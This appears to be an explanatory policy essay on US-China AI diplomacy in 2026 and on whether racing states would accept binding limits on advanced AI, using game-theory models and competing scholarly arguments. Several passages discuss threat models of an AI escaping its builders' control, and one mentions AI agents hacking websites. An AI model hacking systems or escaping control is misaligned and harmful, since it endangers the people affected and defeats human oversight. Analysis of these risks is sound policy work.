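# Whether states racing to build advanced AI will accept binding limits, and how the expected date of AGI changes their incentives

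## What a binding agreement on advanced AI would ask of states, and where diplomacy stands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant mental work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nobody has built a system that everyone accepts as AGI, and forecasters disagree by decades about when someone will. Many researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI fairly quickly, because AGI would be able to design better AI.

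In 2026 the Trump administration began to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) attributes the change to the president's dislike of the word "artificial". This causes confusion, because a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in a White House document covers AI of every kind, including chatbots and drones.

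The United States and China are the two states closest to AGI, and many people describe them as being in a race, with each speeding up its AI development because it fears the other will get there first. A state's first-mover advantage is what it would gain by building AGI before its rival. The hoped-for gain is partly economic, since a country with AGI could buy skilled mental work at the price of electricity and chips, and partly military, in hacking, intelligence, planning and weapons design. A lead might also grow if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes President Trump's summary of the idea, "whoever wins SI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, gives a more defensive reason, arguing that a lead for American laboratories is the best protection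 against Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

The case for limits starts from the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. This would hurt every state, including the one that built the system.

### What an agreement could limit

The most direct limit would cap the amount of computation used to train a model. Training a large model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, often over months, and the total is a rough measure of the model's capability. An agreement could forbid training runs above some number of operations, or allow them only under licence. This approach appeals to arms-control thinkers because chips are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and a large data centre draws as much electricity as a city. The European Union's AI Act already sets a threshold of 10^25 operations,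 but it only imposes extra duties on developers of models above it and does not cap training. As methods improve, developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so negotiators would have to keep lowering any cap.

An agreement could instead prohibit states from doing or permitting certain kinds of research, such as letting AI systems design their own successors with little human direction, or training models to help design pathogens. This would target the danger more directly but be much harder to police, since the evidence may be some code and what a few dozen people know.

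Limits on military use restrict what armed forces delegate to AI without restricting its development. A rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch is the standard example. The mildest option is to require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them to the public. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for this sort of testing. American law does not yet require it. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary reviews of frontier models' cybersecurity risks before release, but the government had not published the criteria when Chen, a Reuters journalist, wrote about preparations for the September talks.

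These options differ greatly in how much they would constrain states. A testing rule might delay a product by weeks. A cap on training scale would require the leading state to stop where it is, which is why most of the dispute about racing and treaties is about caps and research bans. Any of these options would also need shared definitions. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the first meeting of the new US-China dialogue to seek agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The two governments are therefore a long way from agreeing on a numerical cap.

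### Joining, complying, and what "binding" means

A binding agreement needs both participation, meaning that states join, and compliance, meaning that they keep to its terms once they have joined. People often confuse the two, but measures that improve one tend to weaken the other. Strict terms with inspections and penalties make cheating harder, but they also give a wary state more reason to stay out, and a state that stays out breaks no promise. Loose terms bring every state in but may not change what any of them does. Verification, the means by which parties check on one another, affects both participation and compliance, because a state may refuse to join if it can't tell whether its rival is complying.

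A binding agreement creates legal obligations for the states that join it. A state usually signs a treaty first, which commits it only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and becomes legally bound by the treaty's duties when it later ratifies. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so one that a president has signed can remain unratified for decades. Governments can issue declarations and voluntary pledges quickly, without ratification, and abandon them without breaking any law.

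A binding agreement constrains states less than the word "binding" suggests. No world police force makes a great power honour a treaty, and many treaties let members leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Making an agreement legally binding does create a clear record of who owes what, set a procedure for leaving, and make breaking the promise more politically damaging. Whether that damage is enough to restrain a state that thinks it is about to win the AI race is a separate question.

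### The instruments that exist

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is a binding international treaty that has been open for signature since September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the European Union. The United States under President Biden, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed on the first day. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it.

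The convention's exemptions matter more here than who has signed it. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. It also largely exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use. A state could ratify the convention, fully comply with it and still build AGI as fast as it liked. The convention protects people from abuses in how governments and companies use AI, and its drafters never meant it to slow the race.

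The summit declarations have broader membership but carry no legal duties. At Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined. Both Washington and Beijing endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, which offered voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments. That same month, at a conference in A Coruña, Spain, both refused to sign a declaration on responsible military AI that 35 states signed. Neither government consistently signs or refuses, but their choices do follow the stakes, since both accepted general language about safety and refused when the subject was their armed forces.

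The UN General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess the evidence and publish an annual report, which under the panel's mandate may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, with a first session planned for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can write rules that bind a state, yet the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, by contrast, called for the UN to have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

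### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China have not agreed to any binding limit on building advanced AI. As of the end of November 2026, the two governments have a dialogue, a channel for incidents whose workings nobody has publicly described, and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. None of these restricts what either country may train, research or release.

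Official US-China talks on AI began under Biden. The two governments recognised the need for them in November 2023 and met in Geneva six months later, with outcomes that Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls modest. One problem was that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against repeating. Their aims also differed. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the meeting largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the US treated it as risk management for a sensitive technology. The clearest result came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that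 humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's published account of the meeting.

More than two years then passed without another official AI dialogue, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds remarkable given the pace of the technology. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Before Xi's return visit in September, economic officials from both sides met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats.

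At the Washington summit, the US and Chinese governments committed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Each government published its own text, and the two nearly match on these commitments but differ in vocabulary. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, replied that it respects the American wording, but it continued to write "AI". The difference is small, but it shows how separate texts let each side describe the same deal in its own way. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

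The channel could be useful if an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, broke into a power company in one country after its developers in the other had lost track of it. The first government could mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a direct line would let the second explain that it had ordered nothing. OpenAI's admission this year that its agents had hacked into websites makes this scenario more plausible than it once was. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side has said which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each would have to report. Two months later, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the scope was still unclear. Even a well-designed channel would only require a government to talk,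 not to stop building the system that caused the incident.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In the official Chinese account, reproduced by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. In the same account, Trump made a somewhat different request, listing super intelligence with farm products and energy as fields for cooperation.

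In his APEC remarks, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He later sounded softer, telling Fox News that both countries want "moderate regulations" for safety, though not if they destroy trillions of dollars of value, and speaking at the White House of "joint guardrails". These remarks are consistent if he objects to global rules but would accept a modest bilateral arrangement. Nobody has said publicly what the guardrails are.

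The most specific claim from Shenzhen came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He described two different rules, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks out and attacks a single truck would break the first rule but might well be allowed under the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks, and the Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but not armed forces. The only source for the understanding so far is therefore one American official's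 description of a conversation. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities.

Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, but in the same interview he said that the United States must stay ahead. The closest thing to a limit on the scale of Chinese training is American export controls, which Washington imposes alone. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the administration moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres, adding to existing limits on direct sales. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Export controls slow one country's AI development to benefit another and do not limit the country that imposes them, so they are closer to a competitive move than to an agreement.

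China's public position is friendlier to common rules, but it is general. On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for China and the United States to discuss globally applicable rules and standards, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In these calls, neither he nor Xi has proposed a cap on training, a list of forbidden research or inspections that China would accept on its own soil. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead, but still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

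The next occasion for diplomacy is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December at Trump's Doral resort near Miami. Trump says Xi plans to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Their meeting is likely to deal largely with tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) lists the summit's main themes as fewer administrative barriers and simpler economic regulation, energy security, and new technologies. A limit on AI would fit poorly with an agenda on which the host has put deregulation first.

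## The view that racing states will not accept binding limits

Many officials, executives and analysts doubt that the lack of any binding limit on advanced AI is a diplomatic failure that patient negotiators could fix. They think the race itself gives a government good reason to refuse limits, regardless of who is in power or how sincerely they worry about safety.

### Why a sensible government might refuse

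The case for this view starts with the size of the first-mover advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of the argument in his widely read essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compares the effect of superintelligence with the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of a few decades destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, or perhaps only months, could be just as decisive.

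The case for racing also depends on the lead lasting. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a legal scholar's attack on this view, sets out the reasons its supporters usually give for expecting a lasting lead. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions, which followers struggle to match. Export controls keep the best chips away from rivals. Customers who have built a company's AI into their software find it expensive to switch. AI-driven research could widen the lead further. A government that thinks there is a fair chance that second place means permanent subordination has a strong reason to avoid coming second.

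In a race, a limit looks worst to the state that is ahead. If the leader is a year ahead and both states agree not to train beyond the leader's present level for two years, the follower will catch up in the first year and the two will be level when the freeze ends. The leader will have given up its whole advantage and the follower very little. Freezing each state at its own present level would protect the leader, but the follower would have to promise to stay second. It is hard to write a simple cap that avoids both problems.

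The last part of the argument is that racing states will expect each other to cheat. A state that hid ten nuclear warheads from inspectors would gain little against a rival with thousands, but a state that hid one successful AGI project might gain a decisive advantage. Each government therefore has reason to expect its rival to cheat, for the same reason it is tempted to race. Aschenbrenner thinks "breakout", the arms controllers' term for a sudden dash past a treaty's limits, would be so easy and tempting that any arms control arrangement in a tight race would be extremely unstable. He adds that governments have struggled even with climate treaties, which he considers a much easier problem.

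### The prisoner's dilemma

A standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Suppose the yearly payoffs are 5 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for showing restraint while the rival races. The units are arbitrary, and only the order of the payoffs matters in a single round. In each cell below, the first number is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

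| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **The United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 5 a year by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, so it doesn't need to guess what China will do. The same reasoning applies to China, so both race and each gets 1 a year, although each could have had 3 if both had held back.

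A treaty without penalties changes none of the four payoffs. Restraint would become the better choice only if the penalty for cheating were greater than 2 a year, and supporters of this view ask who could impose that on the United States or China.

The table predicts cheating more directly than refusal to sign. If states can break promises without penalty, one that means to race might as well sign the treaty and race anyway. To explain why a state would stay out, the argument must also assume that a treaty would bind one side more than the other. Many Americans believe this. Congress, the courts, journalists and whistleblowers could embarrass a US administration that broke a ratified treaty, while the Chinese government faces no independent press or judiciary. On this view, signing would give the US a payoff of 0 and China a payoff of 5. A country with strong domestic checks may therefore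 be more reluctant to join, even if it would be more likely to comply.

The numbers also don't include the chance that the winner loses control of what it builds. If that risk is large enough, racing while the other side holds back may be worth less than mutual restraint, and the game becomes a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

### A model in which racers cut corners on safety

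*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, adds the risk of an AI disaster to the game and has players choose how careful to be instead of whether to race. The players are development teams, but the model can also be applied to states.

Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *m*, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and the probability that this AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. If the AI is unsafe, disaster follows and every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 minus *e*, the level of enmity. When enmity is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, they regard a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.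 Capability matters less when *m* is small, because a weak team can then overtake a strong one just by skimping on safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have settled on the same safety level. If one team lowered its level slightly, it would be a little more likely to win. Each extra win replaces a rival's safe AI, worth 1 − *e*, with its own, worth 1, so the gain grows with enmity. Lower safety also makes disaster more likely, but only in the cases where this team wins, which is one time in *n* among *n* equal teams. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the expected loss from disaster, at a safety level of *m*/(*ne*), capped at 1.

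With two teams, full enmity and an *m* of 1, the formula gives a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the safety level drops to one fifth and disaster comes four times in five. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter. Enmity reduces safety as much as the number of teams does, since the formula multiplies the two. Halving enmity between the original two teams leads them to take full precautions. However, if teams know their own capability and hardly mind who wins, an extra team can make the race a little safer, because it raises the odds that the winner is skilled enough to take precautions and still win.

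The authors' more surprising result concerns information. They compared the ignorant teams with teams that know only their own capability, and with teams that know everyone's. For two teams with full enmity, their equilibrium formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Skill matters less (*m* = 1) | Skill matters more (*m* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 50% | 0% |
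| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

In this model, teams' ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than public knowledge of them. A team that doesn't know the capabilities gains only a modest improvement in its odds of winning from a small cut in safety, but a team that can see a rival just behind it knows that a small cut could decide the race. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes only a fifth of the possible precautions, while a leader whose lead exceeds the enmity takes all of them. Because of this maximum, wide leads can't make up for the precautions skipped when leads are narrow.

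The result about leads fits Aschenbrenner's advice that the United States should get well ahead so that it has time to be careful near the end of the race. It also suggests a problem for arms control, because inspections that reveal how close the two states are to each other could make both more reckless, unless the inspections also hold them to a limit.

However, the model only partly supports the view that states will refuse treaties. Its teams choose their safety levels alone and cannot make promises, so it can't show that they would reject a treaty. It does show that well-informed players who all dread a disaster can still run a large risk of causing one. This result also depends heavily on the enmity between the teams, which diplomacy can change.

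### Who holds the view, and in what words

Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement is possible, but only once it is clear that the United States will win the race decisively. He would then offer China and other adversaries a share of AI's peaceful benefits in return for giving up the race. He thinks they would accept because they would know they had lost.

The Trump administration put a milder version of the same priority into policy. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. The plan criticises international bodies for burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and Chinese influence, and recommends that American diplomats push for rules that promote innovation. It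 aims to shape international rules in America's favour, but does not argue against a cap that would apply to every country.

Trump's own remarks are closer to the argument about falling behind. In September 2026 he said that without winning at AI "we're going to be put in a very bad position". *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) presents this remark as part of the main American case against regulation. That month he also wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

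He gave a fuller account on 8 November 2026, five days after his party lost both houses of Congress, in an interview with CBS News (*60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). He said he did not mind guardrails but opposed rules that would leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes him as adding, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." Asked whether competition justified accepting the risks, he answered that Beijing would carry on regardless, according to the Arabic paraphrase in Arab48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026). He also said China was about a year behind.

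The belief that Beijing will carry on whatever Washington does covers only the case where China races. Trump did not say what he would do if China did not race, and nobody seems to have asked him. He objected to rules that would lose America first place, which leaves open a rule that slows both countries equally. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) interpreted the interview as a softening. It would be a mistake to describe him simply as someone who refuses all limits.

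He is also wrong that China has no guardrails. Since 2023, Chinese regulators have required security assessments and algorithm filings from providers of public generative AI services, as Abiri describes. Xiao Qian, deputy head of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, made a similar point in Global Times' *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), citing newer Chinese rules for humanlike AI and for agents. She blamed winner-takes-all thinking among American technology companies and argued that competition need not be zero-sum. She is an academic speaking to a state-run newspaper, so her remarks are unofficial but fairly close to an official position. However, these rules apply inside China and give Washington little evidence of whether Beijing would accept a limit on how far its AI can advance.

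American companies have used the race argument for years. Abiri collects examples from their submissions to the government in early 2025, in which OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google wrote of a global competition that policy would decide. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Democrats have used similar language. In his farewell address, Biden called for safeguards but also insisted that America, not China, must lead.

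Abiri cites less evidence for Beijing's views. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen described AI in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, as the "strategic commanding height" of competition between major powers. Abiri infers from such statements that Party leaders see a zero-sum contest for national survival. Gao's phrase fits that reading reasonably well. Xi's words fit it less well, because he also warned officials to prepare for unprecedented risks, and a government can want its own chips without believing that only one country can prosper.

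### How race talk weakens international rules

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each extra month of speed adds more to national security than oversight could by preventing harm. Most of his article is about domestic regulation, but he argues that the same belief also leaves international agreements with little substance. Each power fears that a binding rule will restrain it more than its rival, so negotiators look for wording that restrains neither. By his account, the Bletchley declaration committed its signatories only to meet again. The G7's Hiroshima Process asks developers to report on the risks of their models, but the reports are voluntary.

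He adds that Washington rejects a global pause or strict caps because authoritarian competitors would ignore them, and prefers export controls and voluntary pacts with allies. He argues that Beijing responds similarly, endorsing general principles but warning against any framework that might contain its progress. He reads this as a sign that Beijing will not accept enforceable caps.

That last step goes further than his evidence. The Chinese statements he quotes mostly protest against one-sided obstruction. At the UN Security Council in 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of building exclusive clubs and maliciously holding back other countries' technology, a complaint about American export controls. A government that objects to limits imposed on it alone might still accept limits that applied to both sides, or it might refuse them, and Zhang's speech doesn't show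 which it would do.

### Whether speed buys security

Abiri accepts national security as the racing states' goal but argues that sacrificing regulation is a bad way to pursue it. He thinks doing so makes sense only if a period of unregulated development produces a lasting lead, if regulation slows developers enough to matter, and if reaching the frontier first adds more safety than hasty deployment destroys. He rejects all three assumptions.

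Abiri's best evidence is how quickly leads disappear. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. During 2024 the gap on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. This happened while the United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri argues that ideas spread because companies publish models openly and researchers change employers, and that falling costs let followers repeat results cheaply. He cites DeepSeek, the Chinese company that reported training a model close to OpenAI's best for about $6 million, though he accepts that its total development costs were probably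 much higher.

These figures are weaker evidence about AGI than they look. They are nearly two years old, and by the end of 2024 the leading models were close to the maximum score on MMLU, so the leader had little room to pull away. The figures also describe products that companies sell to the public or give away. A government that thought it had AGI might publish nothing, restrict its researchers' movements and use the system to improve itself, and then the leaks would slow just as the lead began to matter. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, as Aschenbrenner expects.

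Fast catch-up also helps the other side's case, because a leader whose lead lasts only months gives up less by accepting a limit. But a state that pauses alone will also be overtaken within months. Abiri's evidence weakens the temptation to race for permanent supremacy while leaving the fear of pausing alone about as strong as before. In the table above, it lowers the 5 and leaves the 0 unchanged.

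On the cost of regulation, Abiri cites companies that report smoother development under well-designed rules, and studies of environmental regulation, which generally find small effects on competitiveness. This evidence is persuasive for testing and disclosure requirements, but it doesn't carry over to a cap on the scale of training or a ban on a line of research, because those limits are meant to slow developers. A government could believe everything Abiri writes about domestic regulation and still think that a training cap would make it lose the race.

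His argument about security bears most directly on binding limits. He argues that unregulated racing first exposes states to cyberattacks and mass disinformation, then spreads the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and finally pushes governments to deploy AGI that they can't control. If he is right, racing alone isn't really worth 5, because a state that wins the race and loses control of its AI suffers the same disaster as its rival, as in the model of Armstrong and his colleagues. But this will change a government's behavior only if the government believes it, and Trump told a technology conference in September that fears of an AI takeover were "a hoax", as Financial Express reports.

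### Stated motives and actual causes

These sources leave little doubt that American officials and executives cite China when arguing against limits, but they are much weaker evidence that China is the reason there are no limits. People who oppose regulation for other reasons have a strong incentive to present their opposition as patriotism.

Abiri suspects that this happens often, and concludes that the Regulation Sacrifice persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate appearance included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, years before anyone in Congress was debating AGI. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025 against AI laws passed by individual American states. If companies cite China whenever a rule threatens them, the frequency of the argument reflects how well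 it works on politicians, and we can learn little from it about how much the rivalry constrains them. This should also worry supporters of a treaty, since domestic lobbying might continue even if the two governments trusted each other completely.

Trump's change in tone during the autumn of 2026 gives limited evidence of what influences a president. In September he dismissed calls for regulation, even though Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for a slower pace. By November he was offering to work with Democrats on safeguards. The rivalry with China had not visibly eased in those weeks, but he had lost the midterm elections, and Xiao Qian pointed out in Global Times that American voters were opposing data centres and asking for stronger regulation. Domestic politics seems the more likely explanation for the shift, though one man's remarks over two months can't prove it.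 His offer to work on safeguards also falls far short of signing a binding agreement.

Causes are even harder to establish in China because, as Abiri notes, its internal deliberations are closed to outsiders, so scholars have to infer intentions from public messages and changes between drafts of rules. His main example is the 2023 regulation of generative AI. The draft required every provider to obtain a licence in advance, but the final version dropped this requirement while keeping the security assessments and political content rules. The government may have wanted its companies to move faster. The change fits equally well with regulators responding to complaints that the draft was unworkable, since they also removed a requirement that AI output always be true, which no developer could have met.

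The best test of this view would be to offer the United States and China a treaty that limited both equally, with inspections that each trusted. If either refused because it hoped to win the race, that would confirm the view. Neither has received such an offer, so the current lack of a treaty could mean that racing states always refuse limits or that nobody has yet drafted a treaty worth accepting.

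## The view that an agreement serves each racing state's own interest

Some philosophers and policy researchers agree with advocates of racing that governments put their own security first and that superintelligence might let one state dominate the rest. They argue that a government that believed both would want an agreement, because the race would put its own survival at risk.

Some proponents of this view argue that the race between the United States and China is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state has a reason to cheat even when it is sure its rival will hold back, whereas in a trust dilemma that certainty removes its reason to race. A treaty between states in a trust dilemma therefore needs to reassure them more than it needs to punish them.

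### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. A month later, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that the reasons for such a programme are also reasons not to start it.

Katzke and Futerman find that the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed, and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but ask what else would follow if both were true.

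They argue that a decisive advantage would need a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or step in to stop it. The winner would also have to be able to neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. But a nuclear power that expected this would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished. It could use hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, gambling that the war would stay limited. If China can steal the research, it keeps pace and the United States gains little by racing. Better security could prevent the theft, but would give China more reason to attack.

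Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might conceal its progress, but a project of this size would use too much electricity, equipment and staff to stay secret. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, which would mean a close race with no time for safety. A close race would also undermine Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on a comfortable lead.

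They take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that the risk is greater if the racers' own assumption is right. A system that could defeat any army would be a mortal danger to its builder if it escaped control, and a jump sudden enough to leave rivals behind would give researchers very little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of its AI, the company, official or agency that ran the project would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign states. That would make a coup much easier, so the United States might lose its democracy in a race meant to protect it from China.

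This argument applies only to governments that believe superintelligence would give them a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and much American policy language about dominance refers to that kind of lead. Damage to democracy would also not harm everyone involved. Officials who expected to control the system might welcome the extra power, and a one-party state has fewer checks and balances to lose.

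The danger of war is real but uncertain. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that a nuclear power would readily go to war over research that looked harmless, especially while its leaders thought superintelligence was science fiction. But they think a state might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

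Fear of war might also speed up the race. Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma where both end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. He finds possible conditions for cooperation only when he adds the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation. This suggests that supporters of an agreement should stress the danger of losing control more than the danger of being attacked.

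### How sure each side would have to be

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint while the rival races. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better once *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11 per cent. With payoffs like these, inspections could be very unreliable and still keep both states out of the race, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification doesn't have to be perfect.

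However, the bar for restraint is much higher in another example from the same paper, in which the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman concede that a state concerned only with survival would go ahead, because the risk is 10 per cent if it builds and 20 per cent if it holds back. Restraint would be safer only if the United States were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back too.

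The two answers differ so much because of how they treat the state that gets left behind. In the payoff table, that state does almost as badly by racing alongside its rival as by letting the rival win, so it loses little by trusting the rival. In the second example, building first is fairly safe and letting China build first is a disaster. Both situations are trust dilemmas, but an agreement with mediocre inspections would work in the first and fail in the second. Supporters of a treaty therefore have to show both that the race is a trust dilemma and that racing is nearly as dangerous as losing.

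### Whether the winner would dominate

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether winning the race would give a decisive advantage, which Katzke and Futerman grant for the sake of argument. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. To gain power over its rivals, a state might need to reach level 30 while they are still at level 15, whereas the case for racing seems to assume that at some level a one-level lead is enough. Very advanced AI might easily overpower a country that had only today's AI, but fail against one that was a few months behind.

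They give several reasons why a wide gap would be hard to open. Military strength depends partly on having large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics may stop better AI from producing them quickly. Followers can train their models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand a determined and well-resourced state. A desperate enough follower could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, might still open a wide gap, but it would also make loss of control more likely, in which case no state would have the advantage.

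Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider these reasons conclusive, since AI could improve defences against theft, for example. Their argument is also in some tension with the Manhattan Trap, because if everyone knew that winning would not bring domination, rivals would have less reason to start a war to prevent it. But racing looks like a poor choice either way, because rivals have a reason to attack the winner before it wins if it would dominate, and there is less to win if it wouldn't.

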